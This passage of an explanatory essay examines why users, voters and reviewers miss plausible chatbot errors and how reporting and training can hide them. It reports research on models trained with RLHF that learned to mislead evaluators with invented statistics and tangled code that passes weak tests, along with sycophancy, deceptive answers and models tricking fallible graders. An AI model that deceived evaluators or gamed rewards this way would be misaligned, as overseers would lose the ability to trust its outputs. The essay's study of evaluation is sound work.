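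The contestant presumably knew that, but a student who sincerely believed it would have received the same answer and taken it as confirmation. In their final report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organizers note that models tended to agree with users who spoke with authority, even when the users were wrong, and warn that innocent users may cause this by accident. The people most exposed to such errors are therefore also the least likely to report them.

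These results all come from 2023 models, some of them research versions with little safety training, so the success rates can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot fails. A similar contest today would still have the problem of counting only the errors that participants submit.

### When ordinary users go looking for faults

DEF CON contestants had specific goals and prizes to win. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, instead asked 254 people in the United States to talk to a chatbot about whatever they liked and flag any response that seemed problematic, questionable or unfair. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly about topics related to their everyday chatbot use.

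Members of the public who probed a chatbot often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they trusted the chatbot more, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

When a participant found no fault, the chatbot may have handled the question well, in which case trusting it more is reasonable, or it may have made an error that the participant did not recognize. Telling these apart would take someone qualified to judge all 551 conversations. Trust also rose among people who did find a problem, which could be sensible if they had expected something much worse.

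Still, a couple of conversations are weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same study, reports that many participants tested the chatbot with a session of trick questions and assumed it was reliable if it passed. But a chatbot that gets one answer in 20 wrong has a 60% chance of answering ten questions without an error. Participants also took a professional tone, quick responses and citations as signs of reliability.

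Tolsdorf, who led the first phase of the study, says that lay users seem to lack effective ways to test a chatbot systematically. They tend to look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for committing a crime. Checking that a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb doesn't show whether its advice on tenancy law is right.

If using a chatbot makes people trust it more, and people who trust it more report less, then complaints could fall while the error rate stays the same. This is a conjecture, because Tolsdorf and colleagues did not follow participants over months, but it gives developers a good reason not to treat a drop in complaints as proof of improvement.

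### What voters reward

Some crowds vote on answers instead of reporting faults. On a chatbot-comparison site, a user asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed chatbots and picks the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the chatbots on a leaderboard. Search Arena is one such site for chatbots that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes that the site gathered over seven weeks in spring 2025.

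They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. With an extra term for one feature of the answers, such as the number of citations, it is

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βx))

Here a and b are the overall strengths of the two chatbots, and x is the normalized amount by which A's answer exceeds B's on the feature. The votes determine β, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference.

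The number of citations had a coefficient (β) of 0.209, so between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit ahead on citations would win about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%, but it mattered less for simple factual questions.

Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model judge, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer one unit ahead on either would win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters evidently liked citations but did little to distinguish supporting ones from irrelevant ones.

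These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in ways the analysis did not measure. Ding and colleagues' experiment with random citations makes it less likely that this fully explains the correlations. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 5,151 people, in which displays of sources and confidence influenced people's first impressions of an answer. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, which voters on a comparison site usually don't learn.

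The votes are not random, however. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only 19% of the questions on the site were factual lookups, and for many of the others, such as requests for recommendations, the user's preference may be the best standard available. Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. A buyer who wants the chatbot that makes the fewest errors should not assume it is the one at the top of a leaderboard.

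### Specialists in the crowd

Defenders of crowd probing can argue that a crowd includes pharmacists, tax lawyers and security engineers, who will catch errors that others miss. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers of the 2023 challenge, goes further in Computing's *The social engineering of the self*, arguing that "what it means to be an expert is now much broader" than having a PhD. Someone who speaks a minority language or grew up with a single parent can judge how a chatbot describes that life, which a panel of academics may be unable to do.

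Some evidence supports this reply. In the conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined, the expert on Italian comics kept asking about comics until the chatbot invented something. The DEF CON results also suggest that some contestants were much better than others at recognizing a fault. Graders accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions (81%), compared with 42% for all contestants. Part of that gap is due to selection, since winners are by definition people whose submissions succeeded, and they may have chosen easier challenges. The gap is still a reason not to treat a crowd as thousands of identical average users.

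Specialists, like everyone else, mostly ask about what they do not know. A food scientist has little reason to ask a chatbot how to cook kidney beans. The comics expert is an exception because he was testing the chatbot. When professionals use chatbots at work, more answers reach people who can judge them, but even professionals ask mostly about points they have forgotten or never learned.

A specialist who notices an error still has to report it. Contests reward people for doing so. The DEF CON winners in 2023 each received a graphics card worth $4,500. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the following year's event, where 495 hackers could earn cash by showing that the developers of an open model called OLMo needed to disclose more about its abilities and hazards. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose while using a chatbot at home has no such incentive. She already knows the right dose, so she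 can ignore the answer, and the next person to ask may get the same wrong dose.

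## How to estimate what a crowd will catch

A developer can estimate how many reports an error will bring by multiplying four numbers:

expected reports = users × share who meet the error × share of those who can judge it × share of those who report it

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users and 0.2% of them ask a question that brings up a particular error, so 200 people read the wrong answer. Assume that 5% of the people who recognize the error report it. If 90% of readers can judge the answer, as with a miscounted letter, 180 recognize the error and 9 report it. If only 1% can, as with an unusual drug dose, 2 recognize it and the expected number of reports is 0.1.

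To turn this into a probability, let p be the small chance that any one user ends up reporting the error. The chance that none of N users does so is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to exp(−Np), and Np is the expected number of reports. So

chance of at least one report = 1 − exp(−expected reports)

| Share of readers able to judge | Expected reports, 100,000 users | Chance of at least one | Expected reports, 1,000,000 users | Chance of at least one |
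|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% | 90 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Ten times as many users would considerably raise the chance that someone reports the drug dose error, though a 95% chance would take about three million users. In the last row, adding users makes no difference, and neither would a prize or a more prominent report button, because they only multiply the chance that a given user recognizes the error, which is zero.

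The formula assumes that users act independently. But one report can prompt other people to look for the same problem, as happened with Twitter's photo cropping, so reports tend to arrive in bursts. This affects how many reports follow the first one, but not the chance of getting a first report.

The same arithmetic shows how weak silence can be as evidence that an error is absent. If the wrong-dose error exists, the developer has a 90.5% chance of hearing nothing, and if it doesn't exist, the chance is 100%. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that the error exists by 0.905, which lowers a 50% suspicion to 47.5%. For the miscounted letter, silence would divide the odds by about 8,000. Kaur (2026) makes a similar calculation for test sets in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. When 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather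 than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by a factor of only about 1.3.

### What the shares might be

Nobody has measured the reporting share well, and the 5% above is an assumption. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) counted how often 372 Google developers used a coding assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. This is the share of all turns that were rated, but the model uses the share of recognized errors that were reported. If the developers recognized a fault in one turn in ten and used the buttons only to complain about faults, they reported 6% of the faults they recognized. If they recognized a fault in only one turn in fifty, they reported 30%.

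Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Some of that feedback was no more specific than "wrong". They also interviewed 16 users, who mostly responded to a bad answer by rephrasing the question, starting a new chat or doing the work themselves. Several of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback.

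A complaint typed into the chat reaches the developer only if somebody analyses the logs. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the mood of each follow-up message, which gave a signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. This method can raise the reporting share but not the share of people able to judge. They acknowledge that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

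*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on the share of users able to judge an error. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label how much users seemed to know about their topic in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024. It classed 63.9% of the users as novices, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts. If all the proficient and expert users, and nobody else, could judge the error in the example, the expected number of reports would be 0.68 and the chance of at least one would be 49%. This is a rough guide at best. The labels rest on what people typed, so an expert who asks a short question may pass for a novice. They also don't show who can judge a particular error, since a novice can check a sum with a calculator and a proficient programmer can overlook a security hole.

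The model needs the share of competent people among those who *meet* the error, which is usually lower than their share among all users, because people ask about what they do not know. Say 1,000 of the 100,000 users know the right dose. If they asked about it as often as everyone else, 2 of them would meet the error. If they ask a tenth as often, the expected number who meet it is 0.2, the expected number of reports drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the chance of a report falls to 1%. In general,

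average of (exposure × competence) = average exposure × average competence + covariance

and the covariance is negative when the people who know least ask most. A tester who simply multiplies the two averages will then expect too many reports.

In 80.1% of the conversations that Palta and colleagues examined, the user seemed to have less expertise in the topic than the chatbot's replies showed. The few proficient and expert users were mostly in technical subjects such as programming, where people often ask a chatbot to do work they could do themselves. Other things being equal, a crowd should therefore report errors in code more readily than errors about tenancy law.

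### How correct reports get lost

Somebody still has to separate the correct reports from the mistaken ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and users flag 5% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. They would flag 10 errors, miss the other 190, and flag 294 right answers. Only about 3% of the flagged answers would be wrong, so a reviewer would have to read about 30 of them to find one error. Picking answers at random would be only slightly worse, since 2% of all answers are wrong.

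Getting users to flag twice as many wrong answers would raise the share of flags that are useful to about 6%. Cutting mistaken flags from 3% of right answers to 0.3% would raise it to about 25%, so a developer with few reviewers gains more from reducing mistaken flags. However, that reduction would not help find the 190 errors that users did not flag.

People flag correct answers because they distrust them, because they do not understand them, or because the answers do not suit them. One user in the conversations that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked took correct answers about vaccines for propaganda. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide which complaints in real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question. It judged that just under 48% would. The rest were specific to the user,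 as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

A developer with too many flags may have another AI model sort them, but that model can miss the same errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, then kept the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the fault. They showed both revisions to a stronger model. When the researchers had planted the faults, it chose the fixed revision in 55% of cases if a large model had written the revisions and 81% if a small one had. For faults from real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. These are less certain, because a model also classified which revisions were fixed, and its labels for real conversations agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

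### When a majority is right

Counting the flags on each answer helps identify errors only if wrong answers attract more flags than right ones. If 1,000 people see the same answer, and about 50 would flag it if it were wrong but only 30 if it were right, the count is usually enough to tell which it is. A plausible error may not attract more flags than a right answer.

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of this in 1785. In his jury theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two options by majority. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

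C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |

People usually cite the theorem's top row as a reason to trust crowds, but the bottom row follows from the same formula. A user with a false acceptance rate of 60% catches only 40% of the wrong answers they see, and a majority vote of 101 such users would catch only 2%.

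Real voters are not independent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence makes people right or wrong together, even if they never talk to each other. Users judging a chatbot's answer all read the same fluent text, and if they search, they may find the same pages. In a more realistic version of the theorem, voters do well on some questions and badly on others, depending on whether the evidence is misleading. If it misleads most people on a fifth of the questions and helps them on the rest, even an enormous crowd gets that fifth wrong.

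### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority vote fails partly because its cut-off is 50%. The users in the earlier example accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 101 of them voted on each answer, passing only the answers that more than 75% accepted would sort nearly all of them correctly. But a tester without an answer key does not know either rate, and so cannot tell where to put the cut-off.

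*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person to vote for an answer and to predict how other people will vote. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. In their model of the question, two thirds of people vote yes. If Philadelphia really were the capital, about 95% would. Voters know both figures but not which one applies. Those who vote yes think Philadelphia probably is the capital, and on average predict 86% yes votes. Those who vote no expect many others to get it wrong, and on average predict 71%. The average across all voters is 81%, which leaves a predicted 19% for "no".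 The method picks "no" because its actual share, 33%, is higher than predicted.

Giving more weight to confident voters does not achieve this, because people who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as people who were right. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Most of the average predictions in the general knowledge study were close to an even split, so they gave the method little information.

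Prelec and colleagues prove that the method finds the answer best supported by the voters' evidence, if they reason as the model assumes. The proof is for very large crowds, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) makes clear, and small groups do somewhat worse. The method also needs honest predictions, because someone who wants an answer to win can enter a falsely low prediction for it.

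For plausible errors, the method depends on some voters knowing the truth and expecting others not to. That may hold for kidney beans, since cooks who know about the toxin probably also know that many people don't. It doesn't hold for an invented court decision if nobody on the panel can tell that it is invented. If 1% of people know the truth, a panel of 101 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and one or two would hardly change the vote. The method can help settle a doubt, but it won't uncover an error that nobody suspected, because somebody has to choose which answer to put to the panel.

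### Estimating the total from two lists

A developer with a list of reported errors will want to know how many are missing from it. Biologists solve a similar problem, counting the fish in a lake, by taking two catches and seeing how many fish turn up in both. Software engineers have applied this method, *capture-recapture*, to code inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

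Two groups of users separately examine the same chatbot answers. The first finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second group therefore found half of the first group's 40 errors. If it also found half of *all* the errors, its 30 are half the total, and about 60 exist. The lists contain 50 different errors between them, so about 10 are still missing. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, derives the general formula, which is

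total errors = (first group's count × second group's count) / errors found by both

If there are also 140 invented citations that nobody in either group can recognize as fake, the groups still find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, although 200 errors exist, because errors that neither group can recognize don't affect these counts.

Errors that are merely hard to see also distort it. If error i has the same chance p_i of appearing on each list, the estimate comes out at about

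(sum of all p_i)² / (sum of all p_i²)

which equals the true number only if all the errors are equally easy to find, and is otherwise too low. With 50 easy errors that each group has an 80% chance of finding and 150 hard ones at 5%, it gives about 70 instead of 200.

Software engineers have run into the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. The estimate can also be too high if one group mostly examines legal answers and the other mostly examines recipes, because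 their lists of errors will hardly overlap.

The formula does work if one of the two searches is equally likely to find every error, however well hidden. An expert who reads a random tenth of the answers and recognizes every error in them would find about 20 of the 200. About 5 of those would be among the 50 that the crowd had already found, so the formula gives 50 × 20 / 5 = 200. The expert could estimate the total without the crowd, since 20 errors in a tenth of the answers imply 200 in all, but the overlap shows that the crowd caught only a quarter of them.

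### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Testers can also plant errors themselves and see how many people find. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for computer programs, and Pfleeger gives the formula:

real errors = planted errors × real errors found / planted errors found

If a tester plants 50 of these *seeded errors* and users find 5 of them along with 12 real ones, the catch rate is 10% and the estimate is 120 real errors. Unlike capture-recapture, this method accounts for the kinds of errors that nobody notices, provided the tester plants some of them. If the tester plants an invented citation and nobody notices it, it still counts among the 50 and lowers the catch rate. If users find none of the 50, the formula divides by zero, but the catch rate for such errors is probably below 6%.

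The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Pfleeger points out that this is hard to achieve before anyone knows what the real errors are. If the planted errors had been obvious enough for users to find 35 of the 50, the same 12 real errors would have given an estimate of 17 instead of 120.

In tests of AI systems, planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a program that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. The program withheld between 70% and 100% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the language model's own wrong answers. If there were 1,000 real errors, the program would catch 437 of them. A tester who assumed a catch rate of 85% from the planted errors would divide 437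 by 0.85 and estimate a total of 514, about half the true number.

The models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested also repaired planted faults more often than real ones. Without any feedback, the larger model repaired 86% of the planted faults and 70% of the faults that users had complained about, while the smaller model repaired 43% and 26%. The planted and real faults came from different sets of questions, which may explain part of the gap.

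Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted in programs by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults that software generated by making small changes to the code were about as hard to detect as real ones. So a tester cannot assume that planted errors always bias the estimate in the same direction.

The catch rate depends heavily on which kinds of error the tester plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer found 53% of the numerical errors planted in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors, and most systems found more errors when the errors were more blatant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 planted errors in which all the AI reviewers struggled with omissions. Human readers would have different strengths, but a single catch rate for all errors would be just as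 misleading for them, so the tester should calculate a separate rate for each kind.

Pfleeger suggests modelling planted errors on faults from similar past projects. For a chatbot, that could mean reusing, word for word, wrong answers that specialists found earlier. The planted errors would still leave out any kinds that the specialists missed.

The tester also has to make sure that each planted error is actually wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model plant the errors, for example by cutting a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. When people checked a sample, they confirmed 92% of the errors planted in technical answers but only 59% of those in creative writing.

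Finally, a planted error should count as found only if the reader identifies what is wrong. The database program also withheld between a third and two fifths of the right answers the researchers left unchanged, so it would have withheld some of the answers with planted errors even without detecting the errors. Likewise, a reader who flags every second answer will flag about half of the planted errors without noticing any of them.

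## Why fixing reported errors leaves the unnoticed ones

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others, so fixing the errors they report changes the mix that remains. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 errors, half of them obvious and half hidden. In each round of review, people catch 80% of the obvious errors and 5% of the hidden ones, and the developer fixes everything they catch.

| | Obvious errors left | Hidden errors left | Total | Hidden share | Caught in the next round |
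|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 425 |
| After one round | 100 | 475 | 575 | 83% | about 104 |
| After two rounds | 20 | about 451 | about 471 | 96% | about 39 |

Two rounds remove more than half of the errors, which helps users. The number of hidden errors also falls a little, but their share of the remaining errors rises, only because the obvious errors disappear faster.

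However, the reviewers' reports make the improvement look larger than it is. The number of errors reviewers catch per round drops by 91%, from 425 to about 39, while the number of errors in the chatbot drops by 53%, from 1,000 to 471. If users notice errors as often as the reviewers do, they would accept 575 of the original errors and about 433 of those that remain. That is a quarter fewer, but their false acceptance rate would rise from 58% to 92%.

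The example assumes that each error is fixed separately, but developers usually fix a chatbot by retraining it, which can also change answers that nobody complained about. If fixing the 400 obvious errors in the first round also removed 100 hidden ones with the same causes, 100 obvious and 375 hidden errors would remain, and the hidden share would be 79%. Retraining can also introduce new errors. If reviewers who miss a hidden error once will always miss it, further rounds would leave all 475 hidden errors from the original example in place. If retraining adds no new errors, the hidden share rises whenever the fixes remove a larger proportion of the obvious errors than of the hidden ones.

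### How training can reward looking right

Training on human approval can also turn obvious errors into hidden ones. In the standard method, RLHF, people rate a chatbot's answers. The developer then trains a second program, a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, neither the ratings nor the reward model will reliably favour the right ones.

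The share of answers that raters approve is

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that raters accept, and f is their false acceptance rate. With c = 50%, a = 90% and f = 40%, raters approve 65% of answers. Raising the chatbot's accuracy to 60% lifts approval to 70%. But leaving accuracy at 50% and making the wrong answers more convincing, so that f rises to 50%, also lifts approval to 70%. A developer who looks only at approval cannot tell which of the two has happened.

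The formula also shows that the reward for accuracy depends on a − f. When raters accept 40% of wrong answers, raising accuracy by ten points raises approval by five. When they accept 80%, it raises approval by only one. The incentive to avoid errors is therefore weakest for those that people are worst at noticing.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

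The researchers started from small open models and trained the reading model in two separate ways. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and the other used one that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a chatbot-comparison site. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

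People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, nobody judged the same question twice, and people earned more for correct judgements.

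| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase must come from how the wrong answers looked. Carelessness is unlikely to explain it, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones.

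Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it invented more convincing statistics and quotations. The programming model's code became harder to follow. In one case, the earlier program had a clear structure, so evaluators could easily locate the fault. The later program had tangled nested loops and passed every test the evaluators wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

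Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but in this study it did little better than guessing. Deliberately trained faults, like planted errors, can be poor substitutes for faults that arise by accident.

To test whether the reward caused the problem, the researchers retrained the models, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. On a sample of 160 questions, accuracy rose and the false acceptance rate increased much less than before. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators more often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether the code worked. This comparison suggests that an imperfect reward caused most of the problem. But rewarding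 only correct answers requires an answer key, which developers lack for much of what people ask chatbots.

### Flaws in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The training software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. The model answering the questions therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favour arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

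They then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, using full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered a lot. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original setup may also have depended on the older model.

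Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors became more convincing. If the false acceptance rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, people would accept about 20 of the 28 wrong answers in every 100 after training, compared with about 24 of 51 before. Users would be slightly better off overall, although each remaining error would be harder to notice.

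The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has rerun it. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. In the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

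The forum version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their conclusion. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Many real raters do lack that time, but this does not explain why the model being trained should see only a fragment of the passage. The experiment shows that people accept more errors when training rewards persuasion and leaves a model little chance to learn the truth, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a well-run training program. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

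### Wrong answers in place of evasive ones

An evasive answer is an obvious failure, so a chatbot that replaces evasions with plausible errors becomes harder to supervise. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for this change in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text, and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

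Larger models, and models trained further after pretraining, gave more correct answers. But the models with further training also gave many more incorrect answers, because they avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, and they made some errors on even the easiest ones, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

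Zhou and colleagues then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' responses. Participants reliably caught wrong answers only for easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They could tell when a question was hard, but this did not make them reject more of the answers to it. A user who knows that it is hard to name the largest city within 98 km of Altea still cannot tell from the chatbot's answer whether it is right.

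Training on human approval cannot explain all of this. The BLOOM models with further training showed the same shift, although that training used examples of many tasks and no human ratings. Much of the early models' avoidance also consisted of text that did not address the question, which is less useful than "I don't know". The newest models in the study date from 2023, and the trend has not continued uniformly since then, with guessing rates among current models ranging from 4% to 59%.

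### What developers reward now

Developers have since added rewards that do not depend on whether a person likes the answer. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI says it scored answers for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and used the scores in training. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

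OpenAI also gave its model gpt-5-thinking tasks it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing, and rewarded it for admitting this. When researchers later asked about images they had removed, the model answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

This method works because the developer created the obstacle and knows that "I can't do this" is the right response. It helps less with a question about an obscure drug interaction, because the developer may not know the answer either. On a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, gpt-5-thinking declined 53%, a modest improvement on o3's 44%. OpenAI still warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

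### Tests built from users' complaints

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations that users have flagged for factual errors. In *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, the company reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in especially challenging conversations of this kind. It also reported 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

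A flagged sample is useful for checking whether a new model still fails where users caught an old one, but it contains too many obvious errors to represent the rest. In the example with 1,000 errors, users catch 425 in the first round, and 400 of those (94%) are obvious. A new model that avoided every obvious error and repeated every hidden one would make 94% fewer errors on that sample, but only 50% fewer overall.

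Flagged conversations can also contain errors that the user overlooked, so OpenAI measures both whether the new model repeats the flagged error and whether it makes any error at all. In its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors in total. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had mostly fixed the errors that users notice.

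However, the way the sample was chosen could produce the same pattern. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made from the first model's 100 failures, the second would get only about 10 wrong, so it would appear to make 90% fewer errors despite being equally accurate. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of its "prior models". If many of them came from users of GPT-5.5 or closely related models, the comparison favours the newer model.

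The high-stakes prompts avoid this problem because OpenAI chose them by subject and difficulty, whether or not a user had complained, so they can reveal errors that no user noticed. The improvement from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant was larger on these prompts than on the flagged conversations. This is limited evidence that OpenAI fixes more than what people report, because the two samples also differ in subject and difficulty.

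A later report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), adds a sample of typical ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three samples. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by more than 60% on the high-stakes sample, but only by about 30% on the typical and the flagged conversations. OpenAI cautions that all three samples are deliberately difficult and do not measure how often ChatGPT makes errors in everyday use.

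Even a sample chosen without regard to complaints reveals only the errors that the grader can recognize. OpenAI uses an AI model with web access to find factual errors. When OpenAI checked a similar grader in 2025, people agreed with its verdicts on 75% of claims, and where they disagreed, the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. An error that both missed would not appear among the disagreements. Checking claims is also a poor way to find omissions. A grader could confirm that kidney beans need soaking and rinsing without noticing that the recipe never tells the cook to boil them.

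Shorter answers also make the May figures harder to interpret. OpenAI reported "fewer" false claims and described GPT-5.5 Instant's answers as tighter. A model that makes half as many claims will make half as many false ones at the same error rate per claim. The August figures are easier to interpret because OpenAI measured the percentage of claims that were wrong and the percentage of responses with at least one error.

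OpenAI could test whether its models' hidden errors are declining as fast as their obvious ones by showing ordinary users the wrong answers that experts find in each model's responses to the high-stakes prompts. It could then compare the new model's reduction in errors that users accept with its reduction in errors that they reject.

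## Legal errors: what court sanctions exposed and what stays hidden

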